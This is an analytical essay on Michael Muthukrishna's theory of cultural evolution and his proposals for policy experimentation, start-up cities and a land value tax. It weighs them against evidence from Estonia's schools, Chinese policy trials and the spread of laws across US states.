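# Michael Muthukrishna on Rethinking Governance and Experimenting with Institutions

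## The theory of social change behind the proposals

Michael Muthukrishna is a professor of economic psychology at the London School of Economics. He studies how cultures change, and he argues that societies should improve their institutions by trying many arrangements on a small scale and copying the ones that work. His proposals include local policy trials, self-governing "start-up cities", a tax on the value of land and, in the longer term, what he calls "programmable politics". The proposals rest on a theory of how human societies learn, most of which he shares with other researchers.

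Muthukrishna trained as an engineer and changed fields because of climate change. In Mindscape's *Michael Muthukrishna on Developing a Theory of Everyone*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he explained that he doubted competing countries would slow their economies to save the planet, and he wanted to know how people could live together in a changed climate. He has since done much of his research with Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard. In the first half of his 2023 book, *A Theory of Everyone*, Muthukrishna lays out his theory. In the second half, he asks the reader to accept it and works out what it means for government, inequality, education and the internet. In Quillette's *A Theory of Everyone* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that anyone who has read Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* may already know the first half of the book, apart from its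 emphasis on energy.

### Cultural evolution

Cultural evolution is change in beliefs, skills and institutions through variation, social learning and selective copying. Muthukrishna means "evolution" literally. Any evolving system needs variation, transmission reliable enough for good variants to survive from one generation to the next, and selection that spreads better variants further than worse ones. In culture, variation arises easily because people do all kinds of things for all kinds of reasons. Transmission happens through faithful imitation, and selection happens because people prefer to copy those who are successful, expert or already copied by others.

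Muthukrishna described to Carroll an experiment that shows how faithfully children imitate. An experimenter takes a box with one hole in the top and another in the side, pokes a stick into the top, then into the side, and pulls out a reward (fruit for young chimpanzees, a sticker for young children). Chimpanzees and children both repeat the two pokes. Then the experimenter brings out a transparent version of the box, in which the first poke visibly hits a barrier and does nothing. The chimpanzees now skip that poke and go straight for the fruit, while the children keep poking the top.

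On Muthukrishna's reading, the children are doing the cleverer thing. Someone who copies only what they understand can never acquire more than they could have worked out alone, while a child who copies everything picks up recipes that took many generations to assemble. In the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions only when copying was very accurate. The threshold was about 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect copying, if social learning was already widespread, and nearly 1 if the simulated animals began as solitary learners.

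The drawback of such copying is that people keep practices without knowing which parts matter. Fans who admire a singer, for example, buy the singer's perfume. Similarly, a government that borrows the laws of a richer country cannot easily tell which of those laws made the country rich and which had no effect.

### When conditions change faster

In the 1980s Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built mathematical models of when an animal should copy others. Muthukrishna gives the clearest account of the result in Clearer Thinking's *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?* (2024). Where the environment is very stable, genetic adaptation is enough, as with human skin colour, which tracks the strength of sunlight at each latitude. Where it changes all the time, so that the red berries are safe today and the blue ones tomorrow, each animal has to learn by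 its own trial and error. Social learning works best between these extremes. If a drought comes once in two generations, for example, it helps to follow a grandmother who remembers where the water was.

Ice cores later gave researchers a record of past climate. Muthukrishna says they show wild fluctuation followed by a moderate period at about the time humans emerged, as the models predict. This supports the theory but is incomplete, because other animals lived through the same climate and did not build civilisations. Muthukrishna concedes this. He suspects that walking upright made the difference by freeing the hands for tools and gestures, but admits that nobody has a good model of that step.

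Taken at face value, the model implies that when change speeds up, inherited rules lose value because they address past problems, and that societies should experiment more. Muthukrishna did not draw that inference when he described the model to Carroll. He used it to explain how humans came to depend on culture, and his case for local trials starts from path dependence, the way an old constitution or tax code makes later change difficult. He comes closer to the inference in his book and in a paper he co-wrote. The physics teacher Brian Padden, reviewing the book in Religion & Liberty's *An Energetic Theory for the Future of Humanity*, reports its warning that the wisdom of the elderly is in jeopardy when times change rapidly. The co-written paper, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022), coins the term "cultural evolvability" for a society's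 ability to adapt to changed circumstances.

They use Darwin's finches as a comparison. A population whose beaks all fit today's nuts does very well until the nuts change, and then its survival depends on the few birds with different beaks. They also cite an analysis of organisations in 18 industries, in which firms with strong, uniform cultures lost out to more varied ones in volatile times. They acknowledge the drawback of keeping variety, which is that at any time some members will be doing worse than they could with the best available practice.

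Applying the model of animal learning to governments raises a problem, because copying fails in the model when conditions change so fast that last year's solution is already wrong. The proposed programme relies on copying successful policies as well as on local experiments. It therefore suits conditions that change fast enough to make old rules doubtful, but slowly enough that a policy that worked in one city still works when another city adopts it.

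### The collective brain

The proposals also need an account of where new ideas come from. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that a society works as a collective brain, whose members share and recombine ideas to produce innovations that none of them could produce alone. Innovation therefore does not depend on rare geniuses. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus. Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus, arrived at natural selection. Twenty-two people made incandescent bulbs before Edison and Swan succeeded commercially. "To be an innovator, it's better to be social rather than smart," Muthukrishna said in *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), LSE's press release for the paper.

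Three things raise the rate of innovation on this account: the size and interconnection of the population, the accuracy of transmission, and the diversity of what people try. A model that Henrich published in 2004 ties them together. Suppose that every learner copies the most skilled person available. Most fall short by some typical amount, α, but their results are spread out, with a spread of β, and now and then someone outdoes the master and becomes the next generation's model. For the lopsided bell curve that Henrich used (a Gumbel distribution), the best of N learners will on average beat the old master when

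ln N > α/β − 0.58.

If the typical shortfall is five times the spread, a group needs about 83 learners to keep a skill from decaying. For a harder skill, with a shortfall seven times the spread, the group needs about 616. Better teaching reduces the shortfall (α) and more varied attempts increase the spread (β), so either can make up for a smaller population.

Field evidence points the same way. On Oceanic islands, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. In the United States, the 1924 Immigration Act set quotas by national origin and shut out many Italians and Jews. The economists Moser and San studied how invention then changed in the fields where such immigrants had worked. Muthukrishna puts the fall in patents and similar indicators at 68%, in a passage from the book quoted in Bayesian Investor's *A Theory of Everyone* (2024), a sceptical blog review.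 Congress did not base the quotas on which industries were declining, so this is better evidence than a plain correlation. But the quotas reduced both the number of people and their diversity, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

More of each ingredient is not always better. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which each person has a limited learning capacity, b. A person who specialises in one field reaches skill b, while one who spreads the effort over M fields reaches b/M in each. Specialists collectively know more but have less in common, so they find it harder to work together. The same tension appears in real data. Within countries, diversity of birthplace is associated with faster economic growth, while ethnic and linguistic diversity is associated with slower growth.

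Too much connection eliminates variety, because when everyone can see what everyone else is doing, people converge on the current favourite. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that whole societies are still far from that point, and that the danger is in small groups such as laboratory teams. But there are only about two hundred national governments, and they watch one another closely, so their risk may be closer to that of a small group than a whole society.

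### Scales of cooperation and corruption

A society can pool ideas only if its members cooperate, and Muthukrishna seeks to explain the size of the cooperating group. In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *A Theory of Everyone* (2024), a public lecture in Sydney, he said that people look for the group that brings them a higher return than a larger or smaller one would. A founder would prefer to own a whole company, and takes on investors and employees only because a share of a large company is worth more than all of a small one.

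Corruption is cooperation that benefits a small group at the expense of a larger one. An official who gives a public contract to a cousin is behaving well by the family's standards, but harms the state, whose rules require equal treatment for strangers. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe nepotism this way, as loyalty to kin or tribe undermining government. On this view, bad character explains little. Family loyalty is old and comes easily, so it is harder to explain how impersonal institutions ever overcome it. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, credit political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds", but such institutions last only while people gain more from the large group than from the small one. A country that adopts another's anti-nepotism law but leaves its citizens dependent on relatives for work and protection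 has not reproduced the conditions that sustained the law.

### The energy diagnosis

Muthukrishna thinks large-scale cooperation now brings smaller benefits, and he traces the cause to energy. In *A Blueprint for a Better Future Based on Cultural Evolution*, he puts energy abundance first among the book's main ideas. Coal, oil and gas gave industrial societies far more energy than they used to obtain it, which made it worthwhile for millions of strangers to work together. The standard measure of this surplus is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy obtained for each unit of energy used. As EROI falls, Muthukrishna argues, growth slows and people start to see one another's success as their own loss.

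Muthukrishna compares growth to a bus service. People grumble about queue-jumpers but put up with them when a bus comes every five minutes, and they fight when one comes every hour. In a growing market, a neighbour's new pizza shop is a sign that pizza sells, but in a stagnant one it takes customers away, and people are tempted to wreck it. They then fall back on family, ethnicity or religion, and trust common institutions less.

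The link from scarcity to spite has some experimental support. In the "Joy of Destruction" game, a player can pay, say, $2 to destroy $4 of someone else's money and gets nothing in return. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that players destroy more in places where resources are scarcer. This does not establish that falling energy returns caused the loss of trust in rich democracies. For that claim, Muthukrishna relies mostly on timing. He told Carroll that the American dream died around the oil crisis of the early 1970s. Carroll suggested more simply that some institutions are untrustworthy and people are right not to trust them.

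The energy figures need care too. Muthukrishna likes to say that one barrel of oil found another 1,000 in 1919, another 100 in 1951 and another 5 in 2010. These are returns on *discovery*, as his own wording implies, and finding oil is only one part of the cost of using it. For the world's fossil fuels around the turn of this century, published estimates run to about 30:1 when the fuel leaves the ground and about 6:1 once it has become petrol or electricity. The ratios also exaggerate the early decline. The share of energy left over after paying the energy cost is 1 − 1/EROI, which gives:

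| Energy return | Share left over |
|---|---|
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% |
| 100:1 | 99% |
| 30:1 | 97% |
| 6:1 | 83% |
| 5:1 | 80% |

Even if the discovery figures described the whole energy supply, the tenfold drop between 1919 and 1951 would have reduced the energy available to society by less than one per cent. A further fall does significant harm only when the ratio is already low.

Whether it will hurt is disputed. In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) measured the return at the point where energy becomes usable heat or motion. They put the return on fossil fuels at about 3.5:1 over the years 1971 to 2020, so much of the apparent abundance was being lost in engines and boilers. Wind, solar and other renewable electricity exceeded the return they would need to replace those fuels, even after an allowance for intermittent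 supply. Aramendia and colleagues conclude that the energy transition may happen without a decline in useful energy. If they are right, the ceiling that Muthukrishna sees falling need not fall. Muthukrishna speaks well of solar power, provided that someone solves the problem of storage, but he puts more hope in nuclear. Bayesian Investor objects to comparing sources by energy return, because energy is only one cost among several, and argues that on ordinary return on investment solar looks slightly better than nuclear for the next decade.

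A different explanation for the sour mood is that growth continued but most people did not get much of it. Robert Antonucci, a listener, argued in a comment under the Mindscape transcript that median income flattened after the 1970s while mean income kept rising, by 150% on his figures, because the gains went to the top. He cites no source for the number, but his argument is sound up to a point, since having less to go around should hold down the mean as well as the median. Muthukrishna could reply that the person in the middle experiences the same scarcity in either case, and he does say that even a mistaken perception of scarcity can set people against each other. But if distribution is the main problem, cheap energy will not solve it, and there is a stronger case for a tax on land values than for a new generation of reactors.

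### How mature is the science?

Muthukrishna compares the present state of the human sciences to chemistry after the periodic table and biology after Darwin. He told Clearer Thinking that there is now "a formal mathematical predictive theory of human behavior and societal change". In the same interview, he said that between 50% and 75% of findings in psychology and the behavioural sciences fail to replicate. The two statements are compatible, since he complains that psychologists accumulate isolated results without a theory to test them against, but the replication failures leave the new theory with unreliable findings to build on.

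Reviewers disagree about the theory. Page (2024), in *Review of ‘A theory of everyone’ by Michael Muthukrishna*, praises the book as a rare attempt at the unified science that the biologist E. O. Wilson called for in 1998. Padden enjoyed the book but found no attempt to show that its four "laws of life" (energy, innovation, cooperation and evolution) are necessary or sufficient, and no comparison with rival theories. He also doubts that energy can explain literature or fashion. Bayesian Investor thinks Henrich presents whatever theory the book contains more clearly. Padden's complaint is the most damaging, because a framework broad enough to cover bacteria and businesses can accommodate almost any outcome unless its author says what it rules out. The periodic table, for example, ruled out the alchemists' goal of turning lead into gold by a chemical reaction. The social-learning models produced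 a similarly risky prediction about the climate in which humans evolved, but the theory does not yet rule out any particular tax or school system.

This is in tension with the proposals, because if the science could already predict which policies would succeed, nobody would need dozens of cities to find out. Muthukrishna's best defence is his remark to Carroll that biologists know the rules of evolution but still find it difficult to predict how a species will evolve. A science like that can support general advice, such as keeping some variety and copying with care, but governments would still have to experiment to find out which laws are worth copying.

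## Trying policies locally and copying what works

Because path dependence makes a whole country so hard to change at once, Muthukrishna told Mindscape, reformers need somewhere smaller to start. His answer is structured diversity, an arrangement in which many units try different things, failures stay local and successes spread. He argues for it mostly through examples, scattered over several interviews. Put together, the argument runs like this:

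1. Institutions are too complicated for anyone to design well from first principles.
2. When different places do things differently, their results show which arrangements work.
3. If the places are small, failures are cheap.
4. Other places can recognise the successes and copy them.
5. So governments should give local units the power to experiment and make sure that they share what they learn.

The first premise follows from the theory of cultural evolution. If most working practices came from generations of copying and tinkering, no committee understands them well enough to build replacements from scratch. The next three premises are claims about evidence and politics that the theory does not settle.

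### States, companies and start-ups

In 1932 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to start an ice business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country (quoted in DellaVigna and Kim, 2025, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*). Muthukrishna similarly says that Arizona should try something. If it fails, only Arizona has failed, and if it works, the idea "bubbles up" to the top.

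He sees the same pattern at Microsoft, where he says the chief executive, Satya Nadella, turned a monolith into a series of start-ups, and the investment in OpenAI followed. His other business example is Silicon Valley, which he calls "a graveyard of failure" that happens to contain a few enormous winners, though people think of it as a bastion of success. He told Clearer Thinking that information moves freely there because firms cannot hold their staff to non-compete agreements, so one company can hire a whole team from another.

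Muthukrishna uses Enron as a counterexample. The energy company ranked its employees against one another and dismissed those at the bottom, which gave colleagues good reason not to help each other. In his view, then, units need to gain something by sharing as well as compete.

The business cases are weaker evidence than they look. Microsoft's top executives decided to invest billions in OpenAI, so it was not a cheap trial by a small unit. A failed start-up mainly hurts founders and investors who chose to take the risk. Muthukrishna readily admits that the American model is terrible for many people, who would have done better in a salaried job. When a city's experiment fails, it also hurts residents who voted against it and children who had no vote. Failures in small places do little harm to the country as a whole, which is all that Brandeis promised.

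### Leaving a path that is merely good enough

Muthukrishna summarizes his advice to companies, including Uber, with the acronym COMPASS. The O concerns getting off the beaten track. An institution can get stuck where every small change makes it worse, even though some quite different arrangement would be better. For example, a school that abandons conventional exams on its own harms its pupils as long as universities ask for the grades. Teachers, textbooks and exams would all have to change together, and a government that accepts only immediate improvements will never make those changes. Muthukrishna sees the US Constitution the same way, as pretty good, possibly not the best available, and very difficult to redo.

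His remedies are to restructure the organisation, as Nadella did, or to start somewhere new, where the rules don't have to fit existing ones. He also recommends rethinking assumptions "from first principles". This is compatible with the first premise, which seems to rule it out, if reasoning supplies the candidates and trials choose between them. But planners then have a larger role than the talk of evolution suggests, because tinkering will not produce a change big enough to escape a stuck system, and somebody has to design one. It is also hard to tell from a trial of such a large package which part caused the result.

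### Estonia's schools

Muthukrishna has explored Estonia's case in more depth than the others. He visited the week before his Mindscape interview and talked to a former education minister and the founder of the Tiger Leap Foundation. When the Soviet occupation ended in 1991, he said, only half the country had a telephone. Estonia had little money and few natural resources, so it invested in its people. Tiger Leap put computers and internet connections into schools and trained the teachers.

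Estonia's schools and municipalities had a lot of autonomy, so the central government had to offer incentives rather than give orders. Teachers could raise their pay by sharing what they knew on a network called School Life, and they had chances to travel and bring back ideas. Estonia tried a mathematics course proposed by Conrad Wolfram, in which computers do the calculating and pupils learn what a derivative means and when to use one. It also tried having pupils study new material at home and then practise it in class with a teacher's help. Muthukrishna says that what worked locally spread to the rest of the country.

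The results are certainly good. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world, and its 2025 round covered 91 countries and economies. Toome (2026), in *PISA 2025*, sets Estonia's scores beside the OECD averages, and the ranks come from the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026):

| Subject | Estonia | OECD average | Estonia's rank |
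|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 527 | 482 | 6th |
| Reading | 499 | 461 | 8th |
| Mathematics | 508 | 463 | 8th |

Only Asian school systems did better than Estonia in science and mathematics, and Ireland was the only European country ahead of it in reading, by one point. Muthukrishna's description of Estonia as the top of the Western world still roughly holds.

Estonia's scores have fallen since 2018, however, by 24 points in reading and 15 in mathematics. In ERR News' *Estonia ranks among top countries in latest PISA results*, Gunda Tire, who heads international studies at Estonia's Education and Youth Board, calls the results both festive and an alarm bell. The OECD (2026) reports that its members' average reading score also fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning.

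It is much harder to establish whether local experiments produced Estonia's high scores. Estonia first took part in PISA in 2006, about a decade after Tiger Leap began, so there is no earlier score to compare. Tiger Leap was also a national programme that reached every school because of a central decision, so it is a poor example of trying policies locally first.

The ministry's list of possible explanations consists largely of national reforms, such as new curricula in 2010 and a learner-centred strategy in 2014. But one item supports Muthukrishna. From 2006 the state reduced its supervision of schools and gave them common tests and surveys, and schools gradually took over evaluating themselves. This combination of autonomy and common measures is close to what he recommends, because it lets schools see which of them are doing well.

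Comparisons within and between countries complicate the picture further. Pupils in Estonia's Russian-language schools scored 40 points lower in science and 31 points lower in reading than those in Estonian-language schools. If autonomy and sharing were the main cause of success, one would hope that good practice would spread between the two groups of schools. Perhaps it has not, or perhaps the pupils' circumstances differ in ways that schools cannot fix. The United States leaves much of its schooling to states and local districts and scored 463 in mathematics, exactly the OECD average (its sample fell short of PISA's standards, so this figure should be treated with some caution). Singapore, where a single ministry runs the public schools, scored 563. Muthukrishna could reply that American districts have autonomy but don't share what they learn. That may well be right, but it would mean that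 decentralisation achieves little on its own.

Families may matter too. In the OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Estonia and the context in which they learn* (2026), 49% of Estonian pupils fall in the top quarter of the international scale of social and economic advantage. Background doesn't fully explain Estonia's results, since those pupils averaged 554 in science, one of the highest scores in any country for pupils with similar backgrounds. Estonian pupils also didn't report the drop in family support that pupils reported almost everywhere else between 2022 and 2025, and 83% of them believe that effort can raise intelligence, compared with 69% across the OECD.

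Muthukrishna stresses that Estonia spends less per student than the OECD average. If so, the system is efficient, though it shows signs of strain. About 65% of pupils attend schools whose heads say a lack of teachers hinders instruction, compared with 39% across the OECD. The share of pupils in schools short of educational materials rose from 20% to 39% in three years.

In September 2025 the country began AI Leap, a programme named after Tiger Leap that gives upper-secondary pupils and their teachers AI tools and training. The PISA pupils had taken their tests that spring, so their scores cannot reflect the programme. Of those pupils, 58% already used chatbots for help with learning at least once a week, compared with 46% across the OECD, although fewer than average used them to draft written assignments (23% against 29%). AI Leap is another national programme, so it too will provide little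 evidence about what happens when schools choose their own approaches.

### Why a good result may not travel

Muthukrishna wants policy to follow evidence, but he distrusts the common practice of taking a published result and applying it, because so many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Bigger samples and stricter statistics would help, but he thinks researchers would still need a general theory to judge which results to doubt. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, physicists suspected the equipment because relativity had already explained so much else. Someone who reads that a small change to a form makes people save more has no comparable theory for checking that claim.

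Theory should also help to predict *where* a result will hold. Schimmelpfennig and Muthukrishna (2023), in *Cultural evolutionary behavioural science in public policy*, liken interventions to inventions because both apply a science, and warn that attempts to repeat a past success elsewhere often fail because of culture. For example, Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural evolutionary public policy*, describes the record of campaigns against female genital cutting as mixed, with some backfiring where they conflicted with tradition.

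Cultural distance is an attempt to put a number on this problem. The Association for Psychological Science describes a tool that Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2020 to measure how far apart two populations are culturally and psychologically. They adapted a statistic that geneticists use to compare populations, the share of all variation that lies between groups and not within them. For a single survey question, it works out as

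distance = (H_total − H_within) / H_total,

where H is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. H_total is that chance when the two populations are pooled, and H_within is its average inside each population.

If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size answer yes to a yes-or-no question, two people chosen at random from the combined population have a 0.5 chance of disagreeing, and two from the same country have a 0.48 chance. The distance between the countries is the difference between these figures divided by the first, which is 0.04. If the split is 90% and 10%, the chance of disagreement within each country drops to 0.18 and the distance rises to 0.64. Modest differences between countries therefore produce very small distances, because people within each country disagree almost as often as people in the combined population.

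The scores combine answers to many questions from the World Values Survey. They use hundreds of thousands of responses from more than 60 countries, according to *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, a review of organisational research that uses the measure. Researchers usually report distance from the United States, which scores 0 by definition, and the theoretical maximum is 1.

A mayor deciding whether to borrow a policy can use the score as a warning, but not much more. It averages over many traits, so two countries can be close overall and still differ in the one trait a policy depends on, such as trust in tax officials. It also describes whole countries, but Muthukrishna points out that New York differs from Boston. Evidence on how cultural distance affects results is limited too, because so much of it comes from similar places. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence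 for cultural heterogeneity*, which Muthukrishna co-wrote, notes that the United States is vastly overrepresented in psychology generally and in Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated well-known experiments.

### Copying the winner's luck

Even if places were identical, successful reforms would be harder to identify than the fourth premise suggests. Suppose that fifty cities each try a different reform, none of the reforms has any effect, and the cities' results vary by chance along a bell curve. The best of the fifty will still finish, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so its reform will appear to have worked very well. In Henrich's model of skill, a learner who outperforms the master is actually better, so copying that learner helps. But the city with the best results may only have been lucky, in which case cities that copy its reform can't expect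 the same results.

Muthukrishna is aware of the problem. Discussing the US Constitution with Clearer Thinking, he said that other countries were trying all kinds of things at the time, that America could have failed, and that "we forget all the failures". He was arguing for more experimentation, but the forgotten failures are also a reason to be wary of lessons from Silicon Valley or Estonia, since nobody has looked for countries that gave their schools autonomy and saw no benefit.

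The best evidence on large-scale government policy trials comes from China. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 trials that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020. Typically, a ministry announces a trial, selected localities carry it out, and the central government decides whether to extend the policy nationwide.

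More than 80% of the trials were in localities richer than the rest. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to ambitious local politicians who wanted to take part and to ministers who favoured places where they had political ties. Once a trial began, local governments spent almost 5% more in the area concerned, but they did not do so when the policy went national. The effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller after the national roll-out than in the trials.

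The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at windfalls from land sales, which were unrelated to the policies being tested. If a county's land revenue doubled during a trial, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, so officials were choosing policies partly because the trial counties had been lucky.

One reform gave counties more control over their finances by letting provinces deal with them directly. The early trial counties were relatively rich, and the reform helped them. When poorer counties joined later, their economies did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. More than 1,100 counties had become trial sites by 2013, which also bears on whether small failures do little harm. Officials rarely cancel a failed trial outright. They just stop expanding it, which leaves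 others little to learn from.

Much of this comes from a powerful centre that hands out promotions, which Muthukrishna's self-governing cities would not have. The final version of the study, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the three main findings about biased sites, excess effort and naive interpretation. Neither version estimates how China would have fared without trials, so although the research shows that the trials misled the government, it doesn't show that the government would have done better without them.

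### Whom do American states copy?

The United States is closer to what Muthukrishna has in mind, because states choose their own policies. DellaVigna and Kim followed 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had done so. This is consistent with states learning from one another, but equally consistent with neighbours competing or having similar problems. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted the law. Differences in what voters wanted do not explain the change, because the coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55 when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for public opinion and migration between states.

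When Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon the state joined. After the Affordable Care Act expanded the programme, the federal government at first paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, and later 90%. Republican states still held back from the expansion, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

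DellaVigna and Kim could separate effective laws from ineffective ones in a smaller group that economists had evaluated. Party politics had become more important in the spread of both kinds. They could not judge the effectiveness of most of the 602 laws, so they cannot say how much effectiveness matters in general. Still, the fourth premise depends on politicians copying what works, and American politicians increasingly copy their own side, and do so faster than they used to. It is not clear whether cities behave the same way, which matters for Muthukrishna because he wants cities to take the lead.

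### Better trials

The best reply to these criticisms is that they apply only to badly run trials. A government could choose sites by lottery, so that rich and well-connected places had no advantage. It could fix the budget in advance, give the evaluation to people whose careers do not depend on the result, and publish the failures. Some trials already come close to this standard. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias in the choice of sites for cash-transfer and microcredit experiments run by two research organisations, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action. They also mention a study in which training policymakers in causal inference made them more responsive to good evidence. Governments could also use a measure of cultural distance to spread test sites across different kinds of place. In China, counties that had taken no part in a trial gained more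 from the resulting national policy if they resembled the trial sites economically.

Incentives are harder to fix. If every city can read the results for free, each would rather wait for another to experiment first, so economists who model federal systems expect too few experiments. China used promotions to overcome this reluctance, but they distorted the results. Estonia's scheme looks more promising because it paid teachers for sharing knowledge rather than for being right.

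Randomisation is also hard to reconcile with self-government. A lottery requires someone with the authority to assign policies, while Muthukrishna concludes that places should choose their own. Cities that want a reform could instead apply for it, and a lottery could decide which start now and which start in three years. Such a trial would measure the reform's effects only in willing cities, but those are the cities Muthukrishna wants to be free to adopt it.

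## Start-up cities and the land value tax

On Mindscape, Muthukrishna described a start-up city as one that has enough autonomy to try new rules and belongs to a group of cities that learn from one another. Governments could create such cities by devolving power to existing ones or by founding new ones. In his 2024 Sydney lecture, he said that people seem to be good at governing themselves at the level of a city, and gave Singapore, Hong Kong, Sydney and Melbourne as examples. One possible reason is that a city's residents share its roads, water and housing market, and soon notice when something stops working. Small size alone can't be the reason, because each of those cities has more than five million people, several times the population of Estonia.

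The term overlaps with several others. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed the charter city, in which a poor country would hand over uninhabited land for a richer country to manage under rules that had worked elsewhere. Slobodian (2023), a historian critical of the idea, calls this "colonialism by consent". Mark Lutter, who founded the organisation now called the Charter Cities Institute, later revived the idea without the transfer of sovereignty. As 80,000 Hours' *Mark Lutter on trying to end poverty by founding well-governed 'charter' cities* describes it, his version resembles a special economic zone, except that the cities would write their rules from scratch instead of keeping most national rules and removing a few.

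| | Who writes the rules | Who votes | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special economic zone | The national government, which relaxes some business, trade or tax rules | Residents keep whatever votes they had | Firms and workers can return to the rest of the country |
| Romer's charter city | The host country grants a charter and a richer country enforces it | Newcomers consent by moving in, and elections may come later | Anyone, since consent depends on it |
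| Lutter's charter city | A city authority, under the host's constitution and criminal law | Depends on the charter | Anyone |
| Privately run city | A company, within limits that the host sets | Depends on the company's terms | Anyone, though owners have to sell up |
| Start-up city | The city, but Muthukrishna leaves the extent of its powers open | Open | Open, though competition between cities requires people to be able to move |

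Muthukrishna's examples don't settle the open entries. Sydney's residents elect their governments, while Hong Kong's never chose their colonial governor. He said on the Mindscape podcast that start-up cities are a way to move beyond current democracy and might eventually lead to programmable politics, so he does not seem to have ordinary city councils in mind.

### Escaping the old rules

The case for start-up cities begins with path dependence. A family that bought a house under one tax code stands to lose if the code changes, and so do its bank and its accountant. Over time, more people arrange their lives around a rule, so even a bad rule gains defenders. A new city starts without these defenders. Its first residents choose the rules by moving in, and if the rules work, other cities can copy them.

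Other advocates of new cities reason the same way. An essay in The Elysian supports California Forever, a proposed city north-east of San Francisco, partly because it would have no "ossified political system" to fight. Erick Brimen, who founded the privately run city of Próspera in Honduras, told Clearer Thinking that a clean slate lets a city offer more competitive regulation and so attract companies.

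This argument works much better for new cities than for newly autonomous ones. If Australia gave Sydney full control of its taxes, Sydney's present homeowners would still vote. A new city avoids that problem but has no workers, customers or schools to attract anyone. Pueyo, in *The Cold Start Problem of New Cities & States*, uses Dubai to show how long it can take to attract people. In the early 1900s Dubai enlarged its creek, abolished trade taxes and offered merchants free warehouses. By his account, its success took two centuries of growth, including more than a century of steady support for those policies.

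A new city also gets its powers from a national government, which can take them back. Its founders therefore have to win political support within the existing system and keep it. If a reform succeeds because nobody in the new city had anything to lose from it, an established city like London can learn little from that success about how to introduce the reform.

### Did autonomy make these cities rich?

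Muthukrishna told Mindscape that start-up cities are "the engine of development that Hong Kong represented for China". He also named Singapore and Guangzhou as examples, though these are very different cases.

Hong Kong had its own laws, courts and currency. It also had a deep harbour, a position at the edge of a huge closed economy, and factory owners who had fled Shanghai with their capital and skills. Its autonomy probably helped it use these advantages, but few places could acquire them by rewriting their rules. Not everyone shared in the gains. *The Plan to Split Democracies Into Tiny Pieces*, a New Republic review of a book by Slobodian, ranks today's Hong Kong among the most unequal places on Earth.

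Singapore is good evidence that a city can govern itself well. But it is a sovereign country with its own army, so it doesn't show how to get a larger state to agree to leave a city alone, which is the hard part of Muthukrishna's proposal.

Guangzhou is an odd example, because it is an ancient trading city. The usual example is Shenzhen, about 100 kilometres away, which became a special economic zone in 1980. In *By Accident or Design?*, Lundberg asks how much Shenzhen owed to being next to Hong Kong, starting on open land, and having no established state-owned companies for officials to protect. The last two fit Muthukrishna's argument about entrenched interests, but being next to Hong Kong doesn't. Because Shenzhen had all three advantages at once, its growth cannot show how much each contributed.

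Places that copied the policy without the location provide a rough test of which mattered more. Lutter, who favours such cities, wrote in a 2018 essay for Cato Unbound that no country had matched China's success with zones, with the possible exception of Dubai. India passed a zone law in 2005 that borrowed from China's, but he thought it too piecemeal to change much. An advocate can read this as evidence that India gave its zones too little autonomy, but it is also what one would expect if location explains most of Shenzhen's success.

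### A tax on land alone

The reform Muthukrishna most wants start-up cities to try is a land value tax, which taxes the value of a site but not anything built on it. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George argued that landowners grow rich through no merit of their own as a city grows around them. The Washington Examiner's *The ground beneath our feet* recounts how George's followers campaigned for a "single tax" on land alone. Muthukrishna makes the same moral argument. People create businesses, patents and artworks, but nobody created the land, and its value comes largely from what neighbours and governments do nearby.

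He argues on economic grounds that most taxes discourage something useful. Income tax discourages work and sales tax discourages trade, but a land tax can't reduce the amount of land. Suppose someone would pay 10,000 a year to use a bare plot, which is its ground rent, and the tax takes 80% of that. The owner owes 8,000 a year whether the plot holds a car park or a block of flats, so an owner who builds flats keeps all the extra income, and leaving the site half-used becomes expensive.

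Owners resist the tax because it lowers the price of their land. In the same example, a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 for the untaxed plot. After the tax, the owner keeps 2,000 a year, so the price drops to 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000. Whoever owns the plot when the tax is announced loses 160,000. An owner who had borrowed 150,000 to buy it would owe nearly four times its new price.

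Later buyers lose nothing, because the lower price makes up for the tax. The best reason to begin in a new city is that the tax can be in place before the first plot goes on sale. Nobody then pays the untaxed price of 200,000, so no owners take a loss and organise against the tax.

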